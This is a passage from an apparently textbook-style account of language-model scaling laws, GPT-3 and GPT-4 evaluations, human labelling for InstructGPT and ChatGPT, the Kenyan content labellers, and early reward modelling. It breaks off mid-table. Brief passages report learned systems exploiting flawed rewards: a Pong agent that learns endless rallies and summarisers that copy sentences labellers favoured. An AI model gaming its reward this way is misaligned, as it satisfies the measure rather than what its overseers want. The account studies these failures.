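where $C$ can stand for computation, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers found by fitting. The exponent $\alpha$ is small for language models, so it takes many times more computation to lower the loss a little. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor follows a straight line, which makes it tempting to extend the line to models nobody has trained. Nothing guarantees that the line continues, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a scaling law is a local description of experiments. For GPT-3 it did continue. Brown and colleagues found that the trend measured by Kaplan and colleagues held over another hundredfold increase in computation, with only small deviations.

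Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded that most extra computation should go into a larger network. For ten times the computation, their results favour 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. OpenAI followed this advice and trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds this close to what Kaplan's law recommends.

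Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of computation at nine levels and varied the size of the network at each level. The loss was high for very small networks, which could not make full use of the text, and for very large ones, which used up the computation after too little text. It was lowest at a size in between. As the amount of computation grew, the best network size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should therefore be about 3.2 times as large.

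They also fitted a formula to the final losses of all their runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the uncertainty in the text, which remains however good the model is. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of training text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so enlarging the network while training on the same text eventually gains very little. The best split of a computing budget is about 20 tokens per parameter.

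By this rule, GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of the right amount for a 175-billion-parameter model range from 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what GPT-3 used. Alternatively, OpenAI could have trained a smaller network with the same amount of computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations are enough to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or two passes over everything OpenAI had collected.

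#### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, however long they trained them. They could estimate how well a model would do with less text from its loss partway through a long run, but the learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than a completed short run would have reached. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to the embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their parameter counts and Hoffmann and colleagues included.

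Critics have also objected to the later study's wide margins of error and to differences between its three ways of estimating the best split. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the study's published parameter counts did not match the published dimensions of the networks, with errors of up to 15 per cent. When they repeated the fit with corrected counts, the ratio stayed at about 20. This rules out one kind of error, but it is not a replication because they used the original training runs.

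#### How much the imbalance cost GPT-3

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at full scale against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. The two models had nearly the same design and drew on the same collection of text, so Chinchilla probably scored higher because it had fewer parameters and more training tokens.

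GPT-3 scored only 43.9 per cent on MMLU, but the gap between it and Chinchilla is harder to interpret because Chinchilla used 1.8 times as much computation and different text. Gopher, which was just as short of training text as GPT-3, also beat it by 16 points on MMLU. On the trivia test TriviaQA, however, GPT-3 scored 71.2 per cent, Gopher 61.3 and Chinchilla only 72.3 under the same conditions. The choice of training text evidently matters as well as the amount, and scaling laws fitted to a single collection of text do not capture this.

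*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a better measure of OpenAI's wasted computation by comparing how much is needed to reach the same loss under the two rules. Following the newer rule reduces the computation by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. GPT-3 is between the two in size, so OpenAI probably used two to four times as much computation as it needed to. This is a substantial waste, but small next to the hundredfold increases that scaling laws cover.

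Developers today often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), which is more than 200 per parameter for the version with 70 billion parameters. GPT-3's size looks like an even worse choice when running costs are included, although OpenAI had no large public service to run in 2020.

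### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

Brown and colleagues' results show what pretraining alone achieved in 2020. Besides few-shot prompts, the team used one-shot prompts, which included a single solved example, and zero-shot prompts, which gave only an instruction.

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 had to answer trivia questions without consulting any documents. It got 64.3 per cent right zero-shot, 68.0 one-shot and 71.2 few-shot. The best earlier model under the same restriction, a version of T5-11B, had scored 60.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the test's own training questions. A system that searched Wikipedia for answers had scored 68.0 per cent. Examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 much more on two similar tests.

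| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% |

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions nearly tripled when it was given a few dozen examples. These can hardly have taught it the facts needed for thousands of unrelated questions, so it must have learned many of the answers already. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the expected style of answer were unlike its training text, and that the examples helped it adapt.

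"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or only recognises tasks it met in training. Its ability to translate must come mostly from training. Its use of invented words is better evidence that it can learn from the prompt. Given a definition of a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote in the first person about getting one as a gift from an uncle and loving to play it at home. Earlier examples in the prompt showed it what kind of sentence to write, but the word itself was new.

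GPT-3 did badly at comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a test that people designed to defeat earlier language models, the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or neither. One passage describes where a Las Vegas casino is and who owns it, and the statement calls the casino budget-friendly. The answer is "neither", because the passage does not mention prices. GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent few-shot on the test's three rounds, where guessing gives 33 per cent. Only the third score is clearly above chance. All the smaller models scored at about chance. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

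Brown and colleagues thought the direction of reading might be responsible. Each position in GPT-3 can draw only on earlier ones, so the network processes the first sentence without any information about the second. They did not test this explanation by training a model that reads in both directions.

GPT-3's prose was better than its logic. When American participants read short news articles, some written by people and some by GPT-3, they identified the author correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 86 per cent when the machine-written articles came from a model that OpenAI had made deliberately bad.

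### Test questions in the training text

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the test questions. OpenAI tried to prevent this by deleting any passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, along with 200 characters on either side. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug after training and considered another training run too expensive.

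Brown and colleagues split each test into questions that overlapped with the training text and "clean" questions that did not, and compared GPT-3's scores. On TriviaQA, 83 per cent of the questions were clean, and GPT-3 scored 71.3 per cent on these against 71.2 per cent on the whole test, so its result is unlikely to come from memorised test questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell from 82.3 per cent on the whole test to 79.3 per cent on the clean questions, and the paper marks the result with an asterisk. It also marks the result on the Winograd test, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to, because 132 of the 273 items were in the training text. Brown and colleagues dropped several other tests because they found almost no clean questions in them.

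An overlap with the training text does not always include the answer. More than 90 per cent of the questions in some reading tests had a match, but in the cases Brown and colleagues inspected, GPT-3 had trained on the passage and not on the questions about it. The clean questions may also have been easier by chance, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues considered this unlikely because so many tests showed almost no change, and because small models, which memorise less, showed similar changes.

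GPT-4 had the same problem. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training text, and left the BIG-bench results out of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It had also deliberately included some practice problems from GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, so GPT-4's score of 92 per cent on that test is not directly comparable with the scores of models that never trained on them.

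### Predicting GPT-4 before it was trained

OpenAI could afford to train a model the size of GPT-4 only once, so it could not try out many settings and keep the best. It therefore looked for training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, and used small models to predict the large one. The formula was a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is the computation, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. If $b$ were −0.05 (an invented value), ten times the computation would cut the part of the loss above $c$ by 11 per cent, and ten thousand times would cut it by 37 per cent. Over such a large range, a formula without $c$ could easily predict too low a loss for GPT-4, because it would treat all of the loss as removable.

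OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. It measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training text, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. Outsiders cannot reuse the result, because OpenAI did not publish the constants and gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, because the loss on program code does not tell a customer what the model can do. It measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate also fell roughly as a power of computation, and it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, leaving out the 15 hardest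 because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate.

The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and states that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method worked for tasks that small models can already do some of the time. It could not predict when a model would first solve a problem that no smaller model had solved, which is often what people most want to know.

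OpenAI gives one example where a simple extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

#### How much computation GPT-4 took

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 67 times GPT-3's total. It bases the estimate, which it labels low-precision, on the hardware and the length of the training run. OpenAI has published neither, so both must come from outside reports, and the estimate may depend on the leaks about GPT-4's design. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) writes for Epoch AI that GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, and that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data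 centre could complete 23 such runs in a month.

GPT-4's base model did much better than GPT-3 when OpenAI tested both with examples in the prompt. It scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a description, against GPT-3's 79.3. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 96.3 against 51.5. Part of the ARC gap may come from how OpenAI ran the test. It showed GPT-4 all four options and had it choose a letter, but scored GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities of the separate answers. Human ratings cannot explain the improvement, because neither model had been trained on them when OpenAI ran these tests.

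### Why a good predictor need not follow instructions

The loss helps to explain why GPT-3 could answer a request for a frog story with more writing prompts. Suppose that, in the training text, lines like "Write a short story about a frog" are followed by another writing exercise 60 per cent of the time and by a story 40 per cent of the time. A model that predicts these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the story a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 1.42, and further pretraining would push it back towards 60 and 40. More parameters, text or computation would only bring the model closer to the proportions in the text.

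The same applies to other patterns in the text. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a", it assigned a higher probability to a male word than a female one for 83 per cent of 388 occupations. Better prediction did not reduce toxicity either. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and found practically the same average toxicity as for Gopher. Better prediction did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where Chinchilla answered 43.6 per cent of questions correctly and Gopher 29.5 per cent. So better prediction brings some of what users want, but a developer who relies on pretraining cannot choose which parts.

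The training loss counts every token equally, so mispredicting a dose in medical advice adds no more to the loss than mispredicting an adjective given the same probability. Brown and colleagues recognised this limit in the GPT-3 paper. They wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions, and they proposed learning the training objective from people as one remedy.

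## Collecting demonstrations and ratings from people

Before OpenAI could train GPT-3 on people's judgements, it needed requests for people to answer and judge. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, because they had learned to write for a base model by typing the start of a text and letting GPT-3 continue it. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, a user who wants ideas for a boy's name types a numbered list with Alfred, Theo and a blank third item.

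### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI therefore asked its labellers to write the first prompts themselves. For some prompts, labellers wrote any task they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. Others combined an instruction with several solved examples. For the rest, labellers started from the uses people had described when they applied for access to the API. To protect the applicants, a separate labeller first rewrote these descriptions as vague tasks with no identifying details.

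OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to these prompts and, in early 2021, offered the resulting model to customers, who could try it on OpenAI's test page, the Playground. Because this model accepted plain instructions, people began to write them, and OpenAI used their prompts for most of the later work. OpenAI told Playground users in a pop-up notice that it might train future models on what they typed. It did not use prompts from customers' finished products, where informed consent would have been harder to get.

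OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information before training. It put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that the tests would measure how the model did with new customers.

| Purpose | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Human work on each prompt |
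|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write one answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Labellers wrote almost 90 per cent of the prompts for demonstrations, but they invented far fewer separate tasks than the number of prompts in the table. If a labeller wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" with five solved examples, OpenAI could turn it into five training examples, each asking for the sentiment of a different tweet after showing the other four with their answers. Such prompts are long and their answers short. The prompts that labellers wrote averaged 437 tokens, and half of the answers to them had 18 tokens or fewer.

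Customers most often asked the model to generate new text, such as a story, an advertisement or an email. These requests made up 45.6 per cent of the prompts in the ranking data. Another 12.4 per cent were general questions, 11.2 per cent asked for ideas, 8.4 per cent were chat and 6.6 per cent asked for a rewrite. A language-detection program classified about 96 per cent of the whole dataset as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99 per cent or more because the program made mistakes.

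Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether existing public collections of language tasks could replace much of this work. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. Labellers then compared both models with the one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on its roughly 13,000 demonstrations. They preferred the FLAN model's answers only 30 per cent of the time and the T0 model's 27 per cent. The public collections suited this purpose less well because they contain many tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted.

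### Choosing and instructing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they marked which texts were sensitive, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI's researchers did the same marking and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75 per cent of the time. They also graded the written replies and wanted an average of about 6 out of 7.

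In the last part of the test, OpenAI asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. It wanted a team that could do this for many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The final choice of candidates was partly subjective.

OpenAI kept the team of labellers small so that researchers could work closely with them. The researchers trained the labellers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers had to work out what the user wanted, even from a half-finished text, and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They also generally skipped answers they lacked the expertise to judge.

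Answers were supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions for the final evaluation define all three with examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. It does not ramble or assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer says that she did not, rather than calling the reasons unclear. A harmless answer avoids bad real-world advice and contains no sexual or violent material unless the user asked for it.

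These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for something harmful. For the training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". In that evaluation, labellers could favour a less truthful or more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, the difference in truth or harm was slight, and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

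OpenAI had a practical reason for putting helpfulness first in training. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had not yet decided which, since the right choice depends on the product. A model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. But putting helpfulness first had serious drawbacks. InstructGPT followed most instructions even when the result could do harm, and OpenAI then graded it by a standard that its training data had not put first.

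Harm was also hard to label. Early in the project, OpenAI asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrated a protected group or encouraged violence.

The instructions probably also influenced InstructGPT's style. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several unknown factors. The researchers suspect it hedged partly because OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

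### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the text consists of prompts followed by the labellers' answers, so a request for a story is always followed by a story.

OpenAI trained its main SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through all the demonstrations. After the first epoch, the model was already overfitting. It kept improving at predicting the demonstrations it trained on, but its validation loss, measured on demonstrations that OpenAI had held back, got worse. Developers normally stop training at that point. Ouyang and colleagues continued because, after more epochs, labellers rated the model's answers higher, and so did the reward model, the network that predicts labellers' preferences.

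A likely reason is that the loss depends on exact wording, which matters little to a reader. In an invented example, a held-back question has two equally good answers, and the labellers wrote the second. After one epoch, the model gives each good answer a probability of 30 per cent and bad answers 40 per cent in total. After 16 epochs, it gives the first answer 95 per cent, the second 3 per cent and bad answers 2 per cent. If each answer is treated as a single token, the loss rises from 1.2 to 3.5 because the model gives the labellers' answer a lower probability. But the model now gives a good answer 98 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent.

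OpenAI chose the final SFT models by their reward model scores, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. It used the model trained for 16 epochs as the baseline for comparing the others. OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different SFT model, trained for only two epochs with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in, because it found that this helped.

Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, little more than a thousandth of what GPT-3's pretraining took.

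### Ranking answers

To collect rankings, OpenAI showed a labeller one prompt with four to nine answers, most of them from SFT models. The labeller graded each answer from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the answers. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI discarded ties. These comparisons contain less information than the same number of separate judgements would, because a single labeller made all the comparisons for a prompt at one sitting.

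Unlike demonstrations, which contain only answers written by people, rankings can correct the model's own mistakes. OpenAI noted another weakness of demonstrations when it launched ChatGPT. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but labellers draw on their own knowledge. For example, a labeller might know what year a small-town bridge opened and include it in an answer. A model that never learned this fact in pretraining may learn from the example to state years whether it knows them or not.

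A ranking covers only the answers the model produces. If all four frog stories are dull, the labeller can mark the least dull one but cannot show what a good story looks like. This is one reason to begin with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that comparisons are always the most efficient form of feedback, and suggest that labellers could also edit the model's answers or write criticism of them.

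To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so many of these judgements could have been different with another labeller. To estimate roughly how many, suppose that most labellers would prefer one of the two answers, and that each labeller picks it with the same probability. That probability would have to be about 84 per cent to produce 73 per cent agreement, so about one judgement in six would go against the majority. If three labellers voted on each comparison, one result in fourteen would, at three times the cost.

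By collecting one judgement for each comparison instead of three, OpenAI could spend the money on new prompts and get three times as many comparisons. Careless mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but differences of opinion do not. If a fifth of labellers consistently dislike a certain kind of joke, a reward model trained on everyone's rankings will tend to reflect the preference of the other four fifths. OpenAI could not tell such a disagreement from a mistake using a single judgement.

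### Whose judgement the ratings represent

Agreement of 73 per cent is fairly good for such a varied task. In an earlier OpenAI project that used ratings to train models to summarise text, the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. But the labellers were a narrow group. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost 90 per cent had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the team as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia.

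OpenAI's researchers influenced the ratings as much as the labellers did, and possibly more. They picked people who agreed with them in the screening test, wrote the instructions and decided the doubtful cases in the chat room. Some of the later agreement between labellers must come from this selection and training, so it is weak evidence that people in general would agree on the same answers.

The customers mattered too, because their prompts determined which tasks the labellers saw. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, so the customers came disproportionately from the company's networks. Their goals could also differ from those of the people using their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The labellers could not see how anyone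 would use an answer, so they had to guess the intention from the prompt alone.

#### The test with new labellers

In one test of whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its 40 labellers, Ouyang and colleagues hired new labellers from the same suppliers, without screening them, and had them compare the models' outputs. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. They agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, more often than the original team did.

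For the second test, Ouyang and colleagues split the original labellers into five groups and trained a reward model on the rankings of four, repeating this with each group left out in turn. The models correctly predicted which of two answers a labeller preferred 72.4 per cent of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for those in the group left out. The researchers concluded that a reward model loses only a little accuracy with labellers it was not trained on. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so most of what the models had learned also applied to the new labellers.

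Both tests are good evidence that InstructGPT had not memorised the quirks of a few individuals. They do not show whether people of other ages, languages or political views would prefer the same answers, because every participant came from the same two suppliers and the second test used only people who had passed OpenAI's screening. An average can also hide a small group that consistently disagrees. If 5 per cent of labellers had opposite preferences on religious questions, the overall accuracy would hardly change.

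Ouyang and colleagues call the test with new labellers preliminary and do not claim that their labellers, customers or researchers are the right people to decide how a model should behave. They consider it impossible to satisfy everyone with one system, and suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text mainly affects that minority, or training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences. Either proposal would still require deciding who makes the choice.

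### How labellers wrote ChatGPT's conversations

The trainers who wrote both sides of ChatGPT's demonstration conversations could look at replies suggested by a model. These suggestions save typing and may keep the demonstrations closer to what the model can produce, but a trainer in a hurry could accept a plausible mistake.

To produce the rankings, trainers first chatted with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. Trainers could therefore judge each reply in light of the earlier conversation and, for example, mark down one that repeated an event from a story the model was telling. OpenAI repeated this process several times, so later rankings could address the faults of newer versions of the model.

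When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The company has given no comparable account of the people who rated GPT-4's answers.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text

In January 2023, TIME magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported on a different group of workers, who were based in Kenya and worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of pieces of text, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023).

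These workers read passages and sorted them by the kind of harm they contained, and OpenAI used the labels to train a program that detects harmful text. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT relied on Kenyan laborers paid $2 per hour*, the detector was meant to scan for harmful content in ChatGPT and help remove it from training data. The rankings used to train InstructGPT to give answers people prefer came instead from the contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. None of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey gave their nationality as Kenyan.

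Working conditions also differed. About 36 people labelled text for OpenAI at Sama, and each had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, according to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, which cites TIME's report. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* puts their pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. According to Business Today Kenya, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. The workers therefore received at most a sixth of that rate, and the rest had to cover Sama's other costs and its profit.

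All four workers whom TIME interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of what he had read. In OpenAI's own survey of the InstructGPT labellers, about 90 per cent of those who replied agreed that their pay was fair, and none disagreed. The survey was anonymous, but their employer ran it and fewer than half of the team replied.

OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that counselling was available. The workers disputed this. In July 2023, Richard Mathenge and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work, according to the journalist Perrigo's profile of Mathenge in TIME. The petitioners wrote that they had received no psychological support during the contract and had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and other illnesses.

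In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the work was challenging, called it immensely valuable and said that people should do it "humanely and willingly". OpenAI also said that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for data labellers, but it did not respond to the specific claims about support and illness. How much counselling the workers received is therefore unclear from public accounts, though the low pay and the nature of the texts are better established.

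Sama later took on a second job for OpenAI, labelling explicit images, but withdrew over doubts about whether the work was legal and ended its relationship with the company. Sama stopped all content moderation in March 2023 but still labels data for AI. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that assesses employers, gave it 3 points out of 10 for working conditions in Kenya and Uganda, down from 5 in 2023. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum wage, but found that its lowest monthly salary in Kenya, about $238, is below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs. Sama did not let the researchers into its offices, and Fairwork withholds a point whenever the evidence is insufficient, so Sama may have met some of the conditions for which it received no point.

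### Rating work in 2025 and 2026

Since then, AI companies have hired more people with professional knowledge to train their models. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature from 凤凰网 about these workers, explains that a chatbot trained on general ratings can learn to sound intelligent without being reliable. Models can improve at programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields.

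One of them, a former journalist and marketing writer called Katya in the feature, found work through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. She and several hundred others made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot and wrote an ideal answer to each, as InstructGPT's labellers had done, but then also listed detailed criteria that any good answer should meet. One task took several hours, and another worker reviewed the result. Unlike a ranking, written criteria record the reasons for judging an answer good or bad, and others can apply them to new answers.

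Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour there and a poet up to $150. Mercor puts the average for AI trainers overall at $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and some people who label data in Swedish say they have earned as little as 3 euros. Most of the higher figures come from Mercor's advertisements and website, so they show what the company offers rather than what a typical expert earns in a year.

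Better hourly pay has not made the work secure. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days of her starting. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, another contractor says her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. Such pressure may also lower the quality of the ratings, since a hurried rater has less time to check whether a convincing answer is true. Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their time, partly to catch those who have an AI model do the rating.

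Users are another source of ratings. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it invited them to report bad answers through the website and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. Users know what they meant to ask, which InstructGPT's labellers often had to guess. But they don't follow a shared set of instructions, and when they ask about a subject they don't know, they may not notice a false answer. OpenAI has since trained models on users' ratings as well, including in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew.

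Paid raters and users can contribute to the same data. On her second project for Mercor, Katya graded a chatbot's conversations with real users on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

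## Turning ratings into a reward and training against it

OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage of its training, InstructGPT wrote some 256,000 new answers that all needed scores. People could not have scored them fast enough, so OpenAI trained a reward model to predict how people would judge them. The company had worked on this idea since 2017, at first on tasks that didn't involve language.

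### From backflips to summaries

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries an action and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game the reward can be the score, but many tasks have no score. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, although most people recognise one when they see it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips from human choices alone. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

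The team asked people for comparisons instead of scores because their comparisons were more consistent. On standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

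The comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When they were all collected at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had learned only from early clips, so it gave poor guidance once the program began to play differently.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, labellers picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations of a passage from a book. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time.

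Training worked less well for summaries. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 84 per cent of news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. Because the ratings came in continuously during training, the researchers noticed this habit too late.

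For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instead collected ratings in large batches, retrained their models between batches and kept in close contact with the labellers. The models had the same design as GPT-3 and summarised Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the original posters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the advantage over imitation came from writing longer summaries. Several of the same researchers then applied the procedure to customers' requests to produce InstructGPT.

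### Building the reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different final step. It computes a single score $r$ for a prompt and its answer together, instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The reward model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

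The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the first answer.

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
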